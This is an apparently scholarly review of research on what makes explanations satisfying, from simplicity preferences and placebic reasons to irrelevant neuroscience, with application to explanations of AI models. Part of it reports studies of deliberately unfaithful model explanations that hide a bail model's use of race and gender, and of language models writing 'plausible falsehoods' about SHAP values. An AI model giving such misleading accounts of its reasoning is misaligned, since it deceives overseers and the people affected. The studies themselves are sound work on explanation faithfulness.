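The preference for simplicity is weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the questions come from ordinary life. Zemla and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating everyday explanations*, collected real explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and found that people rated those with more causes higher. When asked why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy, people also preferred an answer that combined three reasons (exemptions for some groups, longer lives and rich couples paying the fines) to one that gave only some of them.

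This is compatible with Lombrozo's results because the tasks differ. In the Zorg task, either explanation would fully account for the symptoms, so a second disease added nothing. No single reason fully accounts for China's population, and each additional one makes the outcome less surprising. Johnson and colleagues (2019) propose that people take simpler explanations to be more probable before considering the evidence, and more complex ones to fit the evidence better. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that the preference also depends on how causes and effects are connected. It was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, as in the Zorg task, and it reversed in one of the other arrangements.

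Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. For example, they described a university having a great year and supported this with either one piece of good news or three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three pieces (5.59 on a nine-point scale) than when there was one (4.95). They also expected more complexity when good and bad news were mixed, with the number of details held constant.

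In another of their studies, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. Each additional point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complicated events and by 0.24 for simple ones. The more complex explanations described the same one or two causes in greater depth rather than adding more, so this result doesn't directly contradict Lombrozo's, which concerned the number of causes.

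Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested similar preferences with an AI system that reasons by explicit logical rules, for example to detect illegal fishing. The system records each inference, so the researchers could shorten an explanation step by step and know what they were leaving out. The 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts generally preferred fuller explanations, but without the low-level logical steps. They also marked down explanations that included common knowledge or background they did not need. The low-level steps, common knowledge and background had all contributed to the system's conclusion, so people's ideal explanation left out part of what the system had done.

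### The Bayesian defence and Trout's objection

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that these preferences can add up to sound reasoning. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence: the new probability of an explanation is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) multiplied by the probability that it gives to the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For an explanation E and facts x₁ to xₙ, their version amounts to:

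log p(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + log prior + a constant

- Descriptiveness is Σ log p(xᵢ | E), which measures how well E predicts each fact separately.
- Co-explanation is log p(x | E) minus descriptiveness, which measures how much better E predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated.

Suppose two flatmates fall ill on the same evening. If each had an independent 10% chance of catching a bug, the chance that both would fall ill was 1%. If they shared a meal that had a 10% chance of being bad, and a bad meal always makes people ill, the chance was 10%. Both explanations give each illness a 10% probability, so their descriptiveness is the same, but co-explanation favours the meal by a factor of ten. Someone who prefers the meal explanation because it connects the two illnesses is responding to real evidence.

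Simpler explanations should get a higher prior probability, because an explanation made to fit the known facts by adding exceptions will also fit noise in the data and predict new cases badly. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, found that people's preference for simpler explanations of uncertain data matches the penalties for overly flexible models in formal statistical theories.

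This defence depends on people giving each consideration its proper weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that a conspiracy theorist may give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity, since the theory links everything only by adding elaborate hidden connections. Bayes' rule also doesn't supply the prior, so a preference for few causes is sound only where few causes are more likely.

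The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that people treat the feeling of having understood as a sign that an explanation is correct, even though bad explanations can produce this feeling and good ones can fail to. He attributed the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known, both of which can occur whether or not the explanation is true.

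Trout's objection conflicts with the Bayesian defence, because Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe explanatory values as feelings that signal when someone has found a good answer. Which view is right depends on the setting. The feeling may be informative for a clockmaker who has opened hundreds of clocks and had many chances to learn that a satisfying diagnosis was wrong. Trout's objection is stronger where someone chose the explanation because it was satisfying, or where people rarely find out whether an explanation was true. Most people who read a model explanation never find out whether it was faithful.

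### Why a neural network may not suit these preferences

A neural network learns by repeated small adjustments that reduce its errors. This process doesn't require it to rely on a few causes or use steps a person would recognise. Claude, for instance, adds numbers using two pathways, a method less familiar than carrying the 1. Piasini and colleagues found that people kept preferring simplicity even when it hurt their performance, while certain neural networks did not. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that what is inside an opened black box may have so few of the qualities people value that it barely counts as an explanation.

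The psychology experiments mostly used diseases, clocks and everyday events, so we can only infer how their results apply to neural networks. The clock experiment probably applies most directly, because short explanations of models also leave out other causes. Suppose that postcode, income and age each independently influence 80% of a lender's decisions. Income is then the only influence on 3.2% of decisions, while all three influence 51.2%. A rejected applicant who reads "your income was too low" may think that income was the only reason, without noticing that this requires two common influences to be absent.

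Complexity matching could also mislead people, because the length of an output is a poor guide to how much computation produced it. A short answer to a simple question, such as a one-word refusal, seems to need only a short explanation.

Simplicity may still be useful for understanding networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks develop internal structures that compress information as they learn to handle new cases, and that a good explanation should uncover those structures. If this is right, a compact account of the network may exist, though it need not be compact in everyday language. For example, a network might rely on one regular pattern spread across thousands of units, which takes one line to state in suitable mathematics but pages to describe using familiar concepts.

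### Which explanatory virtues track truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their framework for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, because two research teams had explained how networks perform the same algorithmic task in ways that both seemed valid but could not both be true. Without agreed criteria, researchers would have to suspend judgment or follow their own tastes.

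They distinguish explanatory values, the qualities researchers actually prize, from explanatory virtues, which reliably indicate truth. A valid explanation in this field must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could prove false. To choose among valid explanations, they combine virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation, including the Bayesian one. They treat all of the virtues as signs of truth, assuming the philosophical accounts are correct. The last column of the table gives reasons to be more cautious about some of these virtues.

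| Virtue | What it requires | Does it track the truth about the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the data used to build it. | Weakly, because researchers can adjust an explanation until it fits. |
| Fruitfulness | It also fits data that nobody used to build it. | Yes, especially if the new data come from inside the network. |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions. | It rules out some false explanations but leaves many others. |
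| Precision | It makes definite predictions. | Not by itself, but it makes errors easier to find. |
| Unification | It connects many observations. | Only if the observations really share a mechanism. |
| Simplicity | It has few parts or a short description. | Sometimes, depending on how researchers measure it. |
| Hard-to-varyness | Small changes would make it worse. | It exposes needless patches, but rival explanations can both pass. |
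| Nomologicity | It appeals to general laws or universal principles. | Only as far as those principles hold for this network. |

Simplicity is the most disputed of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank it, along with fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness, as most important for deciding between explanations. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, describes an older division by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who counted simplicity and unification as pragmatic virtues. Such virtues make a theory more useful, which is a reason to prefer it whether or not it is true.

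Each side is right about a different kind of simplicity. Avoiding exceptions bears on whether an explanation is true, because one that needs a new exception for every awkward case will probably fail on the next. Using only a few familiar concepts mainly helps the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves warn that counting the parts of an explanation can mislead, because one very complicated part counts the same as one simple part. For example, "A single feature detects sarcasm" has one part, but a full description of that feature might be very long.

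Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would improve its score, which is the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. This test exposes explanations that researchers have patched to save them from contrary evidence. But it compares an explanation only with slightly edited versions of itself, so two very different explanations of the same network could both pass, and at least one of them would be false.

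Fruitfulness is the best guide on the list, but it depends on which new observations researchers make. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so an explanation of one would predict the other's outputs equally well. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to predict what will happen when they change something inside the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account. Researchers use their account of a network's mechanism to prove mathematically that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better account allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. An elegant but false account does not help them prove this, even if people find it satisfying.

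## Explanations that convince while adding no information

People may accept an explanation that gives them no information because it has the form of a reason. For example, a lender might write, "We rejected your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." The applicant learns only that the application failed, but the sentence contains a "because" and reads like an answer.

Psychologists call an explanation that adds no information "placebic", after the dummy pills in drug trials, which can make patients feel better even though they contain no drug. Experiments can compare three groups of people, who see no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. If people are more accepting with a placebic explanation than with none, the form of the explanation made the difference, and any further increase with a real one comes from its content.

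An experiment that compares real explanations only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the information in an explanation from the effect of its presence. The large reliance experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues had no group that saw placebic explanations, which add no information, so part of the extra agreement they found may have come from the presence of an explanation. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, recommend a placebic baseline for this reason.

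### Requests at a photocopier

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university photocopier in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to start copying and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to go first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The rest also heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as big if they had more.

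| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues had predicted both results. They proposed that people follow a script in which a small favour plus any reason leads to "yes", and that they start to listen to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

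The evidence for this is thin. It rests on the small favours, where 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculated that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The script theory also predicts that the empty reason works better for small favours than for big ones, but the standard error of that comparison is 19 points, too large to support a conclusion. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

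Most people granted a request with no reason when the favour was small, and three quarters refused a request with an empty reason when the favour was big. Retellings often leave out the results for big favours. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who incorrectly wrote that people rejected the request with no reason but accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), ran three more studies at photocopiers and found that people did attend to the content of a reason. They complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Two of the studies also used requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its results. This was only a partial replication, though, and "I don't want to wait" is not an empty reason, since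 the listener learns something unflattering about the speaker from it. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

According to the blog post *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), Scott Key and colleagues replicated the original finding with 129 students. But students who enjoy thinking hard gave way as often as those who don't. This is hard to explain by mindlessness, since we would expect more reflective people to notice the empty reason.

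### Empty explanations from AI systems

Eiband and colleagues moved the experiment to a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

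Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm easier to understand. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

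These groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues described the results without running statistical tests. The placebic explanations were also not quite empty, because, like the real ones, they included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them, rather than the empty clause that followed it ("since it was calculated by the algorithm"). The "real" explanations were not faithful to anything, because the app had no working algorithm.

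Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that also tested whether people had learned anything. Their 189 participants decided at what age hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefit in the long run. A third also saw what the paper calls actionable explanations, such as that a person who will live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

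On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 years after no explanations and 3.05 years after placebic ones, so placebic explanations did not improve accuracy. Actionable explanations were clearly better than placebic ones (p = .0025). They were also clearly better than no explanations when measured by the bonus payments that participants earned for accuracy, but not quite when measured in years.

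Even so, people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable, though this result holds for only one of three survey scales. Two of the three statements on that scale were about enjoying the agent or working with it. On the scale for whether the explanations had helped, the actionable ones scored somewhat higher. The difference was not significant (p = .091), but the scores were not close enough to count as equal either.

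Shymanski and colleagues had also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but the groups were about equally satisfied with the practice section (p = .61). The experiment therefore shows that satisfaction is a poor way to tell good explanations from empty ones, but it gives no evidence that empty ones please people. In an earlier study by the same team, people solved chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant, and actionable explanations again led to better test scores than placebic ones.

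Other experiments have had mixed results on whether an empty (placebic) explanation is persuasive when it comes from a machine, as it may be when it comes from a person. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Pias and colleagues, however, found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

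Explanations with false content can backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations, random ones and none, and found that neither kind increased reported trust. For a classifier that was right 97% of the time, explanations reduced trust. People did not trust a classifier that was right 3% of the time, whatever explanation they saw.

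Readers can see that the specific claims in a random explanation make no sense, whereas a placebic explanation contains nothing that could look wrong. This difference probably affects how convincing each one is.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Other studies have added irrelevant technical material to explanations of psychology. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The researchers made a second version of each explanation by adding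 that brain scans linked the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

This is a two-by-two design in which each explanation is good or bad and either includes the neuroscience or lacks it. It can show whether people prefer good explanations, whether they prefer padded ones, and whether padding helps bad explanations more than good ones (an interaction). If padding raises every rating equally, readers become more generous but can still tell good from bad, much as a shift in criterion leaves sensitivity unchanged. If it mainly raises the ratings of bad explanations, readers get worse at telling good from bad.

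The 2008 study tested three groups: 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised ratings among novices and students. Among novices it helped bad explanations most, so it seemed to hide their faults. It did not raise experts' ratings, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

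People might also like padded explanations simply because they are longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), a follow-up with 322 people, found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. Schwartz (2021), in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, reports from the follow-up work that any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon.

### The 2024 replication

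*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) tested the same 18 findings on 430 people, who ranged from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations, one of each type, on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the effect of padding would depend on both the explanation's quality and the reader's expertise.

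Three results stand out:

- People at all levels of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but not by much (0.89 against 0.20 on average). Even some experts gave two or three points to explanations that only restated the finding.
- Neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose (p < .001).
- The interaction between padding and quality was missing. Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, and no sign of the three-way pattern they had predicted.

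The study did not detect an interaction between irrelevant neuroscience and explanation quality. Its results suggest that irrelevant neuroscience leads non-experts to give explanations higher ratings without making them clearly worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. But the team had planned for 1,000 participants and ended with fewer than 500, so it could have missed a modest interaction.

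Experts rated bad explanations lower when they were padded, whereas experts in 2008 had rated them about the same with or without padding. This effect may not be specific to bad explanations. The final statistical model treats good and bad explanations alike, and according to its coefficients, padding raises ratings among people with a natural-science degree but lowers them among people with a PhD in neuroscience.

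The effect also depends heavily on the particular explanation. Ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. From 2008 to 2022, one member of the team used the curse-of-knowledge example in a course for biology and biochemistry students. In total, 887 students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with neuroscience, while the bad one scored −0.04 on its own and 0.07 with neuroscience. Adding neuroscience therefore lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely changed ratings of the bad one. The same example showed a similar pattern in the online study. The pattern among the students settled only after about 400 had taken part, so experiments with 15 people per group may be too small to give reliable results.

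The broader evidence still supports a small effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople's ratings.

### Brain images, other sciences and labels

Text about neuroscience seems to persuade people more than brain images do. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that readers thought better of the reasoning in an article when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart. But Michael and colleagues later reviewed ten experiments with 1,971 people and found no significant effect of brain images, as Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017) describe in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*. When Michael and colleagues tested neuroscience text instead, the effects were more marked. They suggested that the image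 may have had little left to add because McCabe and Castel's articles already contained neuroscience.

*The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) also found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence. A commentary from the radio station KNKX (2013) did not rule out the effect, because Schweitzer and colleagues had found it under particular conditions, perhaps when the image is prominent and people have no better way to judge the research. A saliency map also looks scientific, but these studies give little reason to think that its scientific look alone persuades people.

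Neuroscience might appeal to people because it describes the mind in terms of smaller parts. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) tested whether this kind of detail also appeals to people in other sciences by adding irrelevant information from the next more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) report in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that people preferred the explanations with the added detail across all six sciences tested. The preference was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to a psychological explanation.

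This wider effect is now in doubt. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Lonergan and Nagel (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with similar materials and could not reproduce it. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract on this work, also reports that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or the reader was liberal or conservative.

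People with advanced training seem better at recognising an explanation that only restates the finding. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in one of six sciences or in philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than in the 2024 replication.

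An explanation can also add no information because it only names the phenomenon. A patient who asks a doctor why their skin itches and is told they have pruritus has learned only the medical word for itching. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor cite experiments by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that also supplied a vacuous label for the phenomenon. This suggests that ordinary readers may find "dormitive powers" a more satisfying explanation than Lipton did. A model explanation can also rely on an empty label, for instance by attributing a rejected loan to a "high-risk profile" when the phrase means only that the model rejected the applicant. Mathematics may have a similar appeal, since Eriksson found that people gave higher ratings to abstracts of research papers that contained bogus mathematical terms.

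### Explanations swapped between cases

It is hard to write an empty explanation that matches a real one in length, tone and vocabulary. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a real explanation from a different case. Their judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. Interpretability researchers use a related control when they apply a method to an untrained network.

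A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and the judges estimated the size of the error in each of 60 forecasts. They always saw the input data, the SHAP values and figures for the model's overall accuracy. In some conditions they also saw a written explanation, either for that forecast or for a different one.

| What the judges saw | Correct estimates | Confidence (1 to 5) |
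|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the matching explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and an explanation from another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Swapped explanations raised confidence about as much as matching ones, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text caused the increase, whatever the text said. This conclusion is stronger than their results justify. Matching explanations significantly raised confidence (p = .002), but the increase from swapped ones fell just short of significance (p = .051). In another of their experiments, which used the same task and data, matching explanations raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant (p = .62). All of these changes are small on a five-point scale.

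Lukassen and colleagues found a larger effect in another experiment, where the explanations did belong to the case. They distorted the input data so that the forecasts became unreliable, and asked the judges to flag unreliable forecasts. The judges caught 30% of them without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations accurately described the SHAP values, but they made forecasts based on absurd data sound sensible.

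### Which additions have good evidence

Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychology makes them slightly more satisfying to people without training in the field. This effect has the best evidence of any in this section and has held up across many experiments. The evidence for technical vocabulary in general is much weaker, since an attempt to extend the finding to other sciences failed to replicate. It is therefore not safe to assume that terms such as "attention weights" make explanations of a model more satisfying, even though mentioning brain circuits has that effect in explanations of mental habits.

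The evidence that empty reasons persuade people is weaker than its fame suggests. The original result concerns a few dozen people and small favours, and the studies with AI systems conflict. If Langer and colleagues were right that empty reasons work less well for big favours, such reasons should also have the least effect on decisions with high stakes for the reader. However, Eiband and colleagues tested only a low-risk choice and left decisions such as medical ones to future work. Vacuous labels could plausibly make model explanations more convincing, but there is little evidence on this so far. Brain images have mostly failed to make explanations more convincing when tested.

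## Agreement with what the evaluator already expects

Most explanations make a specific claim, for example that a model rejected an applicant because of low income. An evaluator who can't see inside the model can compare that claim with little except their own idea of how to do the task. If they would have considered income too, the explanation seems right.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) made this comparison. Participants judged from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. An invented model gave its prediction and highlighted one of the two facts. The main results come from 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model predicted a high income for someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, it highlighted either the degree, which made sense to these participants,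 or the person's youth, which did not. Across such cases, with the predictions held constant, people agreed with 90.7% of them when the highlight made sense and 83.6% when it didn't (p = .017).

The prediction itself mattered much more. When the model predicted a low income for the same kind of graduate and highlighted their youth, a fairly sensible reason, people agreed only about 25% of the time. Another group saw the facts labelled "feature A" and "feature B", so they had little to compare the explanation with. They agreed with 70.6% of all predictions, compared with 54.3% among people who saw the real labels.

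### Explanatory coherence

Judging a claim by how well it fits with other beliefs is often sensible. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) proposes that people accept the hypothesis that fits best with everything else they accept. Two propositions cohere if one explains the other, if they explain something together, or if they play matching parts in analogous explanations. The fit is weaker when an explanation needs many assumptions. Propositions conflict if they contradict each other or offer rival explanations of the same fact. Reports of observations have some acceptability independent of these connections, because experience shows that they are usually true. A hypothesis is acceptable only if it coheres with other propositions, and it becomes less acceptable if it leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained.

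Thagard built these principles into a program called ECHO, which represents each proposition as a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). As Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, describes, coherent propositions have a link of 0.04 and conflicting ones a link of −0.06. A special unit fixed at 1 supports the observations. The program repeatedly replaces each activation a with a new value:

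- 0.95a + n(1 − a) if n is positive
- 0.95a + n(a + 1) if n is zero or negative

Here n is the sum of the neighbouring activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link.

Suppose the only observation is that a lender's model rejected an applicant, and the rival hypotheses are that it used income and that it used postcode. Both hypotheses settle at 0.17 in the network, so they are tied. If we then add the observation that human lenders often reject people with low incomes, and link it by analogy to the income hypothesis with a weight of 0.04, income rises to 0.51 and postcode falls to −0.17. The postcode hypothesis is now rejected, even though the added observation is about human lenders, not the model.

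Coherence is therefore a better guide to the world than to a model. A doctor judging whether a new soap caused a rash can draw on many observed rashes. A loan officer can learn from many borrowers what makes people default, but not what a particular model computes. The officer has to rely on an analogy with human lenders, and a model that learned from data may not work like one. Treating the hypotheses as rivals is also risky. Thagard notes that scientists treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as competing explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction, although both could be true. Similarly, a model can use both income and postcode.

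Evaluators still need their expectations to make use of an explanation. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* argues that, once people have seen a prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them judge whether the prediction is right unless they know something about the task. In its example, an alien who doesn't understand human language can learn that the model associates the word "basketball" with sports articles, but can't know that this is a good association. A person can know this, and could also object to a model that predicts reoffending from race. But that objection is useful only if the explanation is faithful, which agreement with expectations can't establish.

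### A model that uses race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested explanations that leave out the features people would object to. Their model informed bail decisions by predicting whether defendants would flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of US bail records and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. The students unanimously chose to leave out race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two favoured features. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some participants the rules themselves and test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it.

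Next, the researchers made three explanations, each a different set of if-then rules that matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and court record | Same prediction as the model | Would deploy it |
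|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation naming both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation naming neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation naming only the record | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and participants' written reasons confirm this. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations were only correlational, so the features named might not be the ones that drove the predictions. Most people who saw an explanation without race and gender trusted the model anyway. Because everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. With only about ten people per group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between those figures and 10% is too large to dismiss.

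An explanation can closely imitate a model without naming its real inputs, because different features can carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the acceptable one. Their predictions always match, even though the explanation is not faithful to the model.

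The students reasoned sensibly from what they saw. Six others could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found a similar pattern in studies with 818 people. The better a chart helped people understand a biased model, the less they trusted the model, largely because they noticed the bias. Changing the chart to make the bias harder to see raised trust slightly, although the model was no fairer.

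People can also supply the expected reasons themselves. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The displays showed candidates' grades and test scores, which the model ignored. None of the 83 participants fully worked out what the model used. One law student called it unfair because admission test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect predictors, although the model used none of them. People who also saw accuracy figures, charts and similar candidates agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. All of this information was accurate. Because the experiment varied how much information people saw, it doesn't show how much of the extra agreement came from their expectations.

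Telling evaluators how faithful an explanation is may not stop them from favouring one that matches what they expect. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed doctors chest X-rays with highlighted regions and a score for how closely each explanation matched the model's behaviour. The doctors rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 to 2. Among doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly, highlighting the medically relevant region raised the rating by 1.81 points when the score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. Raising the score from low to high added 0.82 points when the region was relevant and 0.11 when it wasn't, but neither increase met the study's strict threshold for significance. Only 22 doctors took part, and the researchers had invented the explanations and scores, so a small effect of stated faithfulness remains possible.

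Language models can introduce the same bias when they write the explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into short texts for people who had received an unfavourable decision. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods". A reader who also assumes that longer experience is better has no reason to suspect the mistake. The two smallest models presented more than half of the favourable features as reasons for the unfavourable decision, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

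### A true explanation that looks wrong

Evaluators can also make the opposite error and reject a faithful explanation because the model did something odd. Suppose a network sorts pictures of clothing, and 95% of the boots in its training pictures appear in front of ships. The network learns to answer "boot" when it detects a ship. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built such datasets by placing clothes on unrelated photographs, and their networks learned to rely heavily on the background when it was strongly paired with the type of clothing.

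An evaluator sees two heat maps for a picture of a boot in front of a ship. The first map comes from a faithful method and highlights the ship. The second highlights the boot, but it comes from an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network at all. The evaluator will probably prefer the second map because the network is supposed to recognise boots. They may also conclude that the network is sound and the first method is broken, and so discard the map that showed the network was relying on the ship.

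High accuracy can make this mistake more likely. If the test pictures have the same pairing of boots and ships, the network will score well, and the evaluator will reasonably assume that it recognises boots. Dembinsky and colleagues found that stronger pairings raised accuracy on such tests but lowered it when backgrounds were random. The evaluator could expose the problem by testing the network on a boot in front of a truck, but not by studying either heat map more closely.

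If the evaluator believes the faithful map instead, they may become too pessimistic about the network's answers. In an earlier experiment described in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people who saw implausible explanations underestimated an image classifier's accuracy, compared with people who saw plausible ones.

### Human-marked rationales as a benchmark

Researchers often turn this comparison into a score. Annotators mark the words or image region that justify the right answer, called a rationale, and an explanation scores well if it highlights the same parts. The annotators never examine the model, so their marks are the same whether it relies on boots or ships. The edge detector would score well for both networks, while a faithful method would score well only for the network that uses the marked evidence. Its low score for the other would reflect a fault in the network, not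 in the explanation.

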